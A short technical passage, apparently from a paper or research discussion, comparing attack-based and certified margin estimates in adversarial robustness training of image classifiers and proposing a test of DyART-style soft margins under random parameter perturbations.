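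An attack's distance can overestimate the decision margin, in which case training puts too little weight on vulnerable images. A certified distance underestimates the margin, and if the bound is loose, training penalises perturbations that couldn't fool the network, which lowers accuracy.

The need for a loss that gradient descent can follow is more likely to carry over. Even with an exact search, the measured margin would jump when a pocket of misclassified inputs disappears, and DyART's soft margin doesn't remove these jumps. Training on a margin loss averaged over small random parameter changes, as Balauca and colleagues did with certified bounds, would test whether the jumps limit the benefit of accurate margins.
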